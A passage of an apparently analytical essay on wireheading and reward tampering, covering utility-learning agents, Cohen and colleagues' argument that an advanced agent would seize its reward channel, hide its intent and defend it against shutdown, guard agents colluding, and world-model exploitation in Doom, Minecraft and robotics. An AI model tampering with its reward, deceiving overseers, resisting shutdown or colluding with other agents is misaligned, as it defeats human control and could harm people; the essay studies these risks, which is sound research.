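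Without a further restriction, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, because it can tamper with the evidence about which utility function is correct. Suppose a chess agent can reach either a neutral position, worth 0, or a loss. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, under which a loss is worth +1. If the agent lost on purpose and fixed its reward sensor at 1, it would become certain of the mistaken function, because only that function fits a reward of 1 after a loss. It expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position, so it chooses to lose.

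Everitt and Hutter's restriction compares two predictions of the reward. One comes from the agent's knowledge of how its actions affect its sensor, and the other from its beliefs about the possible utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the predictions agree for every state that could result. After the deliberate loss, the agent knows that the fixed sensor will certainly report 1, but under its beliefs about utility the probability of a reward of 1 is only 1/3, so the plan is ruled out. With an honest sensor, a loss has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

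Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent restricted in this way values each action by the beliefs about utility it holds before acting. Like the agent that uses present prices, it can't make a plan look better by changing the standard it will use afterwards, but it can still learn from the rewards it receives.

They also ran a small test with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four settings of the reward sensor. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, which left the sensor intact for most parameter values.

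The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the agent's two sets of predictions to agree whenever its sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in a realistic system. The restriction also allows some altered sensors. In the neutral position both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the restriction would allow a sensor stuck at 0, although the agent would have no reason to want one.

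In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence goes straight to the user if it knows the user is trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may want information too much and might interrogate the user by force. It may also ignore a sound correction if it wrongly judges the source unreliable.

### Goals that a simulation can really meet

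In the 2014 survey *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy says that a machine with a task might create a virtual world in which the task is complete and then enter it. He treats this as a form of self-delusion, but whether it is one depends on the task.

An agent that wants real diamonds has no use for simulated ones, just as a writer who wants to produce a great novel has no use for the experience machine.

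A proof is different because one found inside a simulation is still valid outside it. Suppose a program whose goal is to prove a theorem builds a simulated university full of mathematicians, and one of them finds a valid proof. A mathematician outside the simulation could check it line by line. A chess win against a simulated opponent is also a real win, as long as the program's goal doesn't specify who the opponent must be.

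A simulation can also satisfy an agent that cares only about its own experiences. The present-goal reply doesn't apply to any of these agents, because they judge the simulation by their present goal and find that it satisfies that goal. If their designers wanted something more, they specified the wrong goal.

People's goals are usually mixed. Tomasik gives the example of a parent whose utility is their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. An experience machine could make the parent happy, but a parent inside it could no longer look after the children.

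Suppose everyone's happiness is 6 if the parent stays out of the machine, which gives the parent a utility of 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. If entering would raise the parent's own happiness to 10 but reduce each child's to 1, the total would be 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, and the parent would refuse. If entering would instead raise the parent's happiness to 12, with the same effect on the children, the total would be 13, and the parent would enter. The parent correctly predicts what would happen to the children in both cases.

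The retreat argument is strongest for goals that a simulation can meet, since they require no tampering or false beliefs. But even these goals don't always lead to withdrawal. A program whose goal is to find one proof is finished when it finds one, but a program whose goal is to win as many games as possible needs computers and electricity to keep playing. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire more space, matter and energy, and this applies to a goal of playing endless simulated chess.

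### When the goal refers to the wrong thing

The present-goal reply implies that an agent would protect whatever goal it has, including a mistaken one. Suppose designers try to specify diamonds with a set of photographs, and the closest match in the agent's world model is "whatever makes the camera show a diamond". Taping a picture of a diamond to the lens would then fully satisfy the agent's present goal. If the agent also foresaw how a correction would change its behaviour, it would resist the correction, just as the agent with the wrong prices avoided the user.

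Defining utility over states of the world doesn't rule out sensor tampering, because sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter describe a utility function that equals the reward sensor's reading. It is defined over states of the world, as their solution requires, but an agent with this function would fully favor tampering with the sensor. This is a particular problem for an agent that learns its utility function from rewards, because this function fits every reward the agent could observe, whether or not the sensor is accurate.

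The agent's model of the world may also change after its designers have specified the goal. Yampolskiy discusses "ontological crises", in which new information makes an agent revise its basic categories, so that its old reward function no longer fits them. For example, an agent might first model the world as solid objects, some of which are diamonds, and later as atoms. It would then have to decide which arrangements of atoms count as diamonds.

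Yampolskiy suggests that a clever agent might deliberately revise its categories to disable part of its reward function. An agent that judges the revision by its present goal would have no reason to do that, but it could still make the change by accident. Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, and replies that an agent without one will have simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, in which case he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

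### A powerful part of an agent

The reply also assumes that an agent is a single thing with a single goal. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent with a goal about the world could still wirehead if one of its parts became much more capable than the rest. He imagines an AI with separate modules for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting their results, rating those predictions and choosing a plan.

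Suppose the choosing module must select plans with high ratings. In a weak system, it compares the ratings and picks the plan with the highest one. If it became very good at predicting the rating module, it could start choosing actions that would make the rating module give higher ratings later, or even rewire that module. It would then have reason to protect the altered module to keep the ratings high. The utility function might still refer to diamonds, but the part of the system that controlled its actions would be pursuing ratings.

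In a response to Armstrong, a reader asked why anyone would train the choosing module to optimize for future ratings, which don't matter if its only task is to make the best choice now. The reader argued that the other modules are no more likely to cause trouble, because their job is to solve a search or prediction problem, and any plan to gain resources for them would still have to go through the rating module.

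This is a good answer for a module trained on one decision at a time. It is weaker for a module trained on the total of its ratings over a long period, because that module would have the same incentive as any other reward-maximiser. Armstrong's argument therefore identifies one way a whole agent could fail, but doesn't show that greater capability alone would make it fail. The present-goal reply works only if the parts that select actions share the agent's goal about the world, and writing that goal into one module doesn't guarantee that they do.

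### Whether the reply assumes that alignment is solved

Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of capability, "despite opinion of many" that such machines would choose not to wirehead. Defenders of the retreat argument also accuse their critics of inconsistency. They argue that anyone who could reliably make a machine want real wins could presumably also make it want to leave people unharmed.

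The objection is right that the repairs demand a lot of the designer. Hibbard's requires the designer to specify the right thing in a model that doesn't exist yet, and Everitt and Hutter's requires a suitable set of possible utility functions. Everitt and colleagues say that preventing reward tampering still leaves the problem of specifying a good reward function.

But a machine can avoid wireheading with any goal that is about something other than its reward or its sensors, even if that goal is the wrong one. In the gridworld, the agent that starts with the wrong prices pursues rocks, which its designers didn't want, and it still leaves the price tiles alone. There are many such goals, and most are useless or harmful to the designers. Giving a machine one particular goal of this kind is much harder than giving it just any of them.

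The present-goal reply refutes the claim that every sufficiently capable agent would wirehead, since an agent that judges a change of goal by its present goal wouldn't, however capable it became. But the reply can't show that the agents people build will judge changes this way. Designers who train a system with rewards don't write its goal directly, and a system whose goal is to get diamonds may behave exactly like one whose goal is to make its camera show diamonds, until the system can tape a picture to the lens.

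## The box that displays a number: whether an agent that controls its reward leaves the world alone

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, built a thought experiment around this ambiguity. Their agent can't tell from past rewards whether its reward depends on the state of the world or on the image in a camera. It runs an experiment to find out, takes control of the camera, and then uses all the resources it can get to keep that control. This contradicts the retreat argument's fourth premise, that an agent that has secured its reward needs little from the world.

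Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, a number between 0 and 1. The box is never wrong. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions make the number go up.

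The designers might prefer to tell the agent to improve the world. Cohen says nobody has shown how to turn that instruction into a rule for choosing actions, though he doesn't think it impossible. A reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and an agent that acts in the world may be able to gain access to that channel.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. What Cohen calls the distal model equates the reward with the number on the box, while the proximal model equates it with the number the camera records. The two models fit the agent's history equally well because the camera has so far always recorded the number on the box.

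The agent can test the two models by arranging for a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it to hang in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. The distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, predicts 0.6. The proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera sees, predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so it drops the distal model. The designers wanted it to believe that model, but any experiment that separated the two would have favored the proximal model, because the reward does pass through the camera.

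One of the interviewers suggested doing the same thing during training and telling the agent, perhaps with a button, that those rewards don't count. The proximal model could still fit the evidence if it included an exception, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the proximal model so unwieldy that the agent would never consider it, and he would like someone to study the idea.

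### The six assumptions

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions about a very advanced agent and its surroundings:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what information is worth.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
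4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action available to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward, even if people objected.
6. An agent much more capable than its opponents will probably beat them in any game that it is possible to win.

An example shows how the second, third and fourth fit together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and the agent gives the proximal model a 10% chance of being right. The agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and if the proximal model is right, it can then take over the camera without losing any more reward. With 1,000 steps left, testing is worth 999 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 639, compared with 600 for working throughout. With five steps left, testing is worth 2.56 and working is worth 3, so the agent keeps working. If it gave the proximal model only a one-in-a-billion chance,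 testing would be worthwhile only with more than about 1.5 billion steps left.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a planet, a computer and a routine that evaluates positions, so the program would never test the second. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work needs to add almost nothing to form the proximal model. The argument therefore applies to general-purpose agents and gives no reason to expect the same of narrow ones, however skilled.

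The first assumption has met the most resistance. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained system does not aim for reward. One of the interviewers explains this view with the example of a breeder who picks the best of ten dogs at a task and breeds from it. The breeder selects for performance, but the dogs never learn that they are being selected, so none of them wants to be.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each. To do well, the agent has to work out the goal of each game early, using something it observes, such as the score, as evidence. It could tamper with whatever evidence it uses. A chatbot might similarly learn to seek the words "perfect, that's great" from its users, and could get them by interfering with the microphone.

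This is a good reply for agents that keep learning their goal from a signal they can observe. It is much weaker for a system whose goal was fixed by the end of training, because that system may use new observations to learn how to reach its goal without changing the goal itself.

The interviewers also raised human evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who mostly don't aim at it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have lived. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a world model could test a policy on simulated sperm banks before any existed. Better training should close such gaps, but only if the algorithm simulates the right cases, and it could close them by producing an agent that aims at the intended task.

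### From control to protection

An agent that taped a number over the lens would not keep its reward for long, because people would notice and switch it off. Cohen therefore expects a capable agent to do nothing that looks wrong until it can take control permanently. It would then put all available energy into a fortress around the process that issues its reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. Bostrom has similarly conjectured, according to The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*, that a wireheaded AI might devote its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption". Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser guarded its own code for the same reason.

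The interviewers proposed several easier plans. The agent could seal itself in a room with its camera and its sheets of paper, but Cohen points out that a comet might hit the room. It could change its code so that the memory cell holding the reward always contained the maximum, but it would foresee that its operators might shut it down the next day. It could erase its memory of low rewards, but it has no evidence from experience that forgetting a reward increases the total.

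The agent might even edit its own forecasts so that it became certain it would survive. But if it judged the edit by its current forecasts, as the diamond-gathering agent judged a change of prices by its current prices, it would see that the edit had made it no safer.

Other AI systems might not be able to stop it. Cohen imagines that people appoint somewhat weaker agents as guards. If those agents also want to control their rewards, the stronger one can offer to build a helper that secures maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Two equally matched agents could each contribute to a comet defence. The offer is less attractive than he suggests, because a guard would have to trust the stronger agent to keep its promise once it no longer needed the guard's silence. Even so, people could not rely on a guard that would accept such an offer if it were credible.

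In the interview, Cohen doubted that somewhat less advanced agents would cause smaller versions of the same disaster, because an agent that can't win would be switched off for trying and would do better to behave. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. They warn that tests are unlikely to uncover the danger in sufficiently capable agents, and propose that governments forbid developers to build them. The argument is also hard to check, because good behaviour from weaker agents would be expected whether Cohen is right or wrong.

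### How much security is worth

Suppose an agent that controls its reward gets 1 per step and has a constant chance *p* of losing the reward for good after each step. It values a reward one step away at a fraction *d* of a reward now. Its expected total V is the 1 it gets now, plus the same total one step later if it still has its reward:

V = 1 + d(1 − p)V, so V = 1 / (1 − d(1 − p)).

A fully patient agent has *d* = 1, and its total is 1/*p*. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% per step raises that total from 100 to 1,000. With *d* = 0.9, the same reduction raises it only from about 9.2 to 9.9.

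The last column of the table shows how many steps, at most, the agent would go without any reward in order to build the protection, if its risk stayed at 1% during construction.

| Value of a reward one step away | Total at 1% risk | Total at 0.1% risk | Steps of reward worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 154 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 229 |

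The impatient agent would not give up even one step's reward for a tenfold cut in risk, while the fully patient one would give up 229 steps' reward. An impatient agent would still take protection that didn't reduce its reward, and, as with the delusion box, much of the protection may not reduce it once the reward is fixed at the maximum.

Cohen gives a more extreme example. He says an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward over the next million years would act to reduce that chance to one in ten million. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per year and a failure would wipe out all million years of it, reducing the risk raises its expected total by about 0.9, which is less than one year's reward. A small penalty for using energy would outweigh that gain. But designers can't impose the penalty through the reward, because the agent now controls the reward. They would have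 to build it into the way the agent plans, and Cohen says it is unclear how to do that.

He also says that once the agent is extremely confident of its reward, unprecedented actions, such as taking its own computer apart, become less attractive because something might go wrong. So the agent has reason to act against people if they are the main remaining threat, but to do less if the main threat is its own mistakes.

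### Agents with less to protect

A cap on each reward doesn't remove the incentive, because the table's totals are all based on a maximum of 1 per step. A cap on the total helps more. Suppose an agent wants only 100 rewards and must keep its reward safe for 100 steps to collect them. Its chance of success is 37% if the risk is 1% per step and 90% if the risk is 0.1%, so it has a strong reason to protect itself until it finishes. An agent that needs only five steps gains less from the same reduction in risk, since its chance rises from 95% to 99.5%. After collecting the last reward, neither agent has anything left to protect, unless it doubts its own count and keeps collecting to be sure.

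A short horizon has a similar effect. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, designed an agent called BoMAI, which shares a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and by then the operator has already given all of that episode's rewards. Nothing BoMAI causes outside the room can affect those rewards, so it has no reason to cause anything there.

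A human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, and BoMAI hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor while handing over control less and less. They also show that its world model will eventually reflect that outside events don't affect its reward, but this result depends on an assumption they could test only with experiments. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation to run.

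BoMAI might still wirehead, for instance by manipulating the operator into giving high rewards for false answers. Cohen calls this bad but not a disaster, because the damage would be limited to the operator's mind. He sees a greater danger that an agent that cares only about the next hour could try to break the clock that ends the hour. Designers therefore have to estimate how long that would take, which may be far less time than a takeover. Although BoMAI cares only about the present episode, it can learn from all its past ones.

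Cohen also discusses agents that stay close to human behaviour. A quantiliser imitates a person but picks from the best few per cent of what that person might do. This is safe if the imitation is accurate. But an imitator that is unsure may give a one-in-a-million chance to a plan no human would follow. A quantiliser that picks from the best trillionth of the possibilities can then choose that plan, and in practice it behaves like an ordinary maximiser. Cohen would prefer developers to use plain imitation, because no human has ever taken over the world.

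### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

The researcher David Manheim, siding with the retreat argument, suggests that an unsafe AI is far more likely to tamper with its own reward than to look for distant ways of changing the world, and that an AI able to spend its time tampering has no further need to become more intelligent. Hackable rewards would then be a mild safeguard. Research that makes AI indifferent to reward tampering would remove that safeguard, and if the rest of the alignment problem remained unsolved, the result could be a more capable and more dangerous system. On this view, moderate progress in safety could be worse than very little. Manheim had moderate confidence in the argument as a whole, and less in its later steps.

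The obvious reply is Cohen's argument that an agent in control of its reward would want to stop its operators from shutting it down. Manheim answered that he was concerned with an earlier stage. Training a superintelligence is a long process, and a system that starts hacking its reward partway through might never become one. This version of the argument is more plausible, because a system can be clever enough to corrupt its training but still much too weak to defend itself.

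But wireheading can act as a safety valve only if developers leave it alone. They want systems that do something besides hack their rewards, so they will fix a reward channel that a system has exploited, with or without safety researchers' help. If a system wrecks itself, they can try another design within weeks. Manheim's suggestion is still a fair warning about priorities, because work that only makes rewards harder to hack could remove an early failure that developers would notice while leaving later ones in place.

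Tomasik is less sure that capable systems would wirehead. He thinks wireheading may be uncommon, because most agents are either too simple to know how or clever enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. A simple learner might wirehead by accident, as a light-seeking robot might by pressing itself against a bulb forever, but it would just get stuck. An AI whose goals concern the outside world would probably spread into space to gather resources. He admits that the argument is speculative, that he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves, and that experience may prove him wrong.

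If Tomasik is right, wireheading offers little protection, because it stops only systems too simple to be dangerous. But his division leaves out Cohen's agent, which understands the world well and still pursues the reward signal. That agent would know how to tamper with the signal and have a reason to, and it would need resources afterwards.

### Civilisations that turn inward

Long before Bach's tweet, writers suggested that civilisations retreat into pleasure to explain the Fermi paradox, the lack of any sign of alien life. The Conversation reports that by 1964 Lem was speculating that technological civilisations might become "encysted" in their own virtual pleasures. At a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent suggested that civilisations collapse into meditative and intoxicated bliss instead of expanding. The psychologist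 Geoffrey Miller, in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), called virtual entertainment the "Great Temptation" for any technological species. He pointed out that the companies receiving the most patents in 2005 mostly made computers and electronics, whereas people might once have expected a company like Boeing to lead.

The futurist John Smart gives the inward turn a different cause. His 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, and end in something like a black hole. He argues that such places may be ideal for computing, learning and harvesting energy. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, again describes advanced intelligence as possibly "developmentally-fated" to go there. In Smart's account, civilisations withdraw to pursue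 their existing goals in a better place, not to wirehead.

Smart's paper predicts that radio leakage from a young civilisation will reliably stop as the civilisation matures, and that planets with signs of life will be rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the oldest civilisations would already have left. Astronomers could check both predictions. Failing to detect other civilisations is weak evidence on its own, because we would also detect none if none had ever existed.

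The main objection is again selection. In a version of his essay for Prospect, Miller conceded that inherited differences in personality might let some lineages resist the temptation and last longer. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, ask whether wireheading could explain the silence and conclude that natural selection would probably prevent it. Most people today have no interest in trying opiates, even though they know about them and could get them. Turchin and Denkenberger also think it unlikely that everyone would succumb to the same pleasure at the same time.

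Withdrawal could explain why we have detected no other civilisations only if it were almost complete in every one of them, because even a tiny remainder could grow back. If 99.9% of a civilisation withdrew and the rest grew by 1% a year, the remainder would reach the civilisation's original size in about 700 years, a very short time in the history of a galaxy.

Smart anticipates this objection. He compares civilisations that stay in ordinary space to failures of biological development, which are very rare late in an organism's growth. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has worked on their genes over many generations. Civilisations would turn inward as reliably only if something had selected for it. Smart suggests that black holes help universes to reproduce, which would provide that selection, but this idea is far more speculative than the fact he wants to explain.

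Selection, though, requires time and survivors. Turchin and Denkenberger wonder whether humanity would have time to adapt if new ways of stimulating the brain arrived quickly, since heavy use lowers fertility and life expectancy and could contribute to a collapse. Those who withdraw may also refuse to leave their resources to anyone else. The agents in *The shape of heaven* threatened anyone who came near their simulation, and Cohen's agent would defend its reward with all the energy it could collect. The more convincing Cohen's argument is, the less wireheading can explain why we see no signs of other civilizations, because a galaxy of such agents should be full of their defences.

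When Tomasik asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2014 whether AI systems were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber gave the same selection argument. It holds as long as there are many systems and those that wirehead are outcompeted. It would fail if a single system took control of the world before wireheading, because no competitor would be left to replace it. Developers also select among systems, but they can reject only the wireheading they notice. A system that aimed to control its reward, but kept working until it could do so, would pass every round of selection.

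## Agents trained inside simulations they have learned

Cohen's agent and the agents with delusion boxes are theoretical. The closest real systems to an agent in a self-made simulation are programs that practise inside a learned world model, a neural network that imitates an environment well enough to stand in for it. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early example, a program that practised a level of the shooting game Doom inside its own model of the level and found tricks that failed in the real game.

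### A Doom level made of predictions

In the level, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). A program solves the level if it averages a score of more than 750 over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber's program had three parts. A vision network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A predictor took those numbers, the program's latest action and its memory of earlier frames, and gave probabilities for the next 64 numbers and for whether the player would die. A controller chose the actions and had only 1,088 adjustable weights, compared with about 4.4 million in the vision network and 1.7 million in the predictor.

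The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the vision network and the predictor on the recordings. They then trained the controller without the real game. At each step the controller chose an action, the predictor sampled the next frame from its probabilities, and the controller responded to that frame. An evolutionary algorithm tested batches of controllers in this imitation and based each new batch on the ones that had survived longest. The controller played the real game only after this training.

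### Fireballs that never came

In early experiments, the controller learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games, and others that sometimes made a fireball vanish as it formed, neither of which works in Doom itself. The predictor had been trained only on random play, so its predictions were unreliable for movements that are rare in random play. The controller also had access to the predictor's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game engine instead of just watching the screen.

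They then trained controllers at five temperatures. The temperature sets how randomly the simulation picks among the next frames that the predictor considers possible.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions score an average of 210 in the real game. The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures scored slightly less than that, despite nearly perfect scores in the simulation.

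Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 90% chance of holding its fire and a 10% chance of shooting. The usual way to apply a temperature is to raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the monster shoots 10% of the time. At 0.1, the 9 to 1 odds against shooting become 9¹⁰ to 1, so it shoots about once in 3.5 billion steps. At 1.15, it shoots about 13% of the time.

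Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters did not shoot fireballs, whatever the controller did. The largest gap in the table therefore comes mostly from a broken simulation, in which the controller had nothing to dodge and learned nothing. The movements that extinguished fireballs are better evidence that the controller exploited the predictor's errors.

Added randomness brought the fireballs back and made tricks unreliable. Suppose a trick works only if a monster holds its fire for 50 steps in a row. If the chance of it holding fire at each step is 99.9%, the trick succeeds 95% of the time, but if the chance is 95%, the trick succeeds only 8% of the time. Dodging is useful in both cases and in the real game. Too much randomness made the simulation so hard that the controller learned less, which is why the score in the real game fell again at 1.30.

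The controller's tricks are on the border between wireheading and other reward hacking. The routine that counted the steps the player survived worked properly, but the predictor that produced the monsters also determined when the player was dead.

### Agents held by a noisy screen

Ha and Schmidhuber suggested that an agent could improve its world model by looking for situations that the model predicts badly. One way to encourage this is to reward the agent for surprise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in 54 environments, mostly video games, usually with no other reward. Many learned to play well. Dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that it no longer surprised them, so they learned to stay alive.

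The reward for an observation is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent's model gave it. In base 2, the reward is 0 for an observation with a probability of 1 and about 10 for one with a probability of one in 1,000. The reward for seeing a new corridor falls as the agent learns what it looks like. But a television that switches at random among 1,000 equally likely pictures gives a reward of about 10 every time, because learning doesn't make the next picture easier to predict.

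Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents with only that reward never found the room, while agents that were also rewarded for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, which drastically slowed learning. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

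The prediction-seeking ideal agent in Ring and Orseau's model would instead leave the same television on one channel forever. Neither agent would build the rich, pleasant world of the retreat argument, because the prediction-seeker would be satisfied with a blank screen and the surprise-seeker with static. The surprise-seeker is also not wireheading, because its reward function correctly measures how badly it predicted a real observation.

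According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so that static gives no reward. Other remedies have been less complete. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested random network distillation, a curiosity method meant to avoid the problem, and found that the noisy television still attracted the agent more than anything else. Adding a memory of past surprises weakened the attraction and improved performance by about 25%.

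### Current world models

World models have improved greatly since 2018. Dreamer is a prominent series of agents that learn in them. The third version, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human data, but it gathered its experience by playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it play the real game. They trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning inside that model. In 1,000 real games of an hour each, the policy made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent they built from a general vision-language model and trained only to imitate the recordings made the pickaxe in 11%.

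Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside several learned models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. A policy rewarded for building in such a world could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the model to generate the rest.

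Several features of Dreamer 4's training limit this kind of error. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates the human players, and every imagined episode starts from a recorded moment of real play. The world model is not given the policy's task, so the task can affect its predictions only through the policy's actions. Hafner and colleagues also trained its predictions on an ordinary sample of play, because training on clips selected for success would have made it predict success too often.

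Robots provide a harder test, because a video model can show a successful grasp when the real gripper would miss. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video model with about 5 billion parameters. At first, the success rate could keep rising in the simulator while lagging behind outside it. They then started some simulated episodes just before the decisive moment of a task, so that errors had less time to build up, and retrained the simulator on recordings of the improved policy.

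Those recordings were much more useful than extra recordings of the original policy. This was tested on two groups of tasks in a conventional robot simulator, which served as the real environment. Adding 1,000 recordings of the original policy to the first 1,500 raised average success from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The full method also improved success on physical robots. One arm's average success on three tasks rose from 51% to 80%, and a less precise arm's rose from 16% to 29%.

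### A collapse that the simulation did not show

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, studied a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A policy controlled one team and practised in imagined games of 1,400 steps, whereas agents that learn in imagination typically look only 15 to 20 steps ahead. The policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six rounds of training.

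None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulation tracked the collapse. Simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, compared with 0.84 for real kills. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the simulation gave too much reward for gaining experience safely and the reward included a penalty for dying.

Kieto removed the penalty, tied the policy to the version that had done best in real games, and kept retraining the world model on the policy's latest games. Before retraining, the model predicted the fall of defensive towers accurately in its original data, but in the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as happened. Retraining reduced this to 1.16 times. In a controlled comparison, policies that practised in the retrained model won 58% of their real games, compared with 49% for those that practised in the old one.

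The final policy won 70% of its real games from one side of the map, while the player supplied with the game wins every time from that side. Neither could win from the other side. The policy also kept habits that suited the simulation, where heroes died less than half as often as they did in real games. In the real game, it lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed.

### Why some exploitation remains

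A better world model reduces these errors, but it would have to be nearly perfect to rule out exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that such a pair exists for almost any imperfect model of a finite environment if the policies can vary continuously. This is true even among policies that are close to the best. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a pair, or that the difference between the two policies will be large.

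The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and the designer will accept a reversed ranking as long as the model and reality don't both favour their preferred policy by more than one step's full reward. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any next event. The safe horizon, meaning roughly how many future steps count towards the agent's total, is then

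1 + 1/√δ.

An error of 1% allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. A horizon of 1,400 steps, the length of Kieto's imagined games, would need an error of about one in two million. He succeeded with a much cruder model, which shows that training can work far beyond the guaranteed range if somebody keeps checking the results in the real game.

Short horizons are a common remedy for this reason, according to a survey also titled *World Models* (2026). They seem to work in simple cases. The agent in *Dream-MPC* (2026) looks only a short way ahead and replans after every step. The paper found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum.

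Another remedy is to give less weight to doubtful predictions. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to estimate how unrealistic each imagined clip is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced the reward accordingly. With a penalty strength of 0.3, a reward of 1 in a clip rated 0.8 becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. A physical robot then succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for Jiang and colleagues' method and 27 for the original policy, though the three-attempt lead over Jiang and colleagues' method could easily be chance.

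A world model's confidence is a poor guide to which of its predictions to doubt. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, point out that a network can make a sharp prediction about a combination of state and action it has never encountered. They trained world models to estimate how much experience supports each prediction. This measure raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the usual measure, the spread of the predicted outcomes, missed them all. Their agent multiplies its trust in each step, so 90% trust per step becomes 35% trust in a state ten steps ahead.

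### Placed in the simulation and judged outside it

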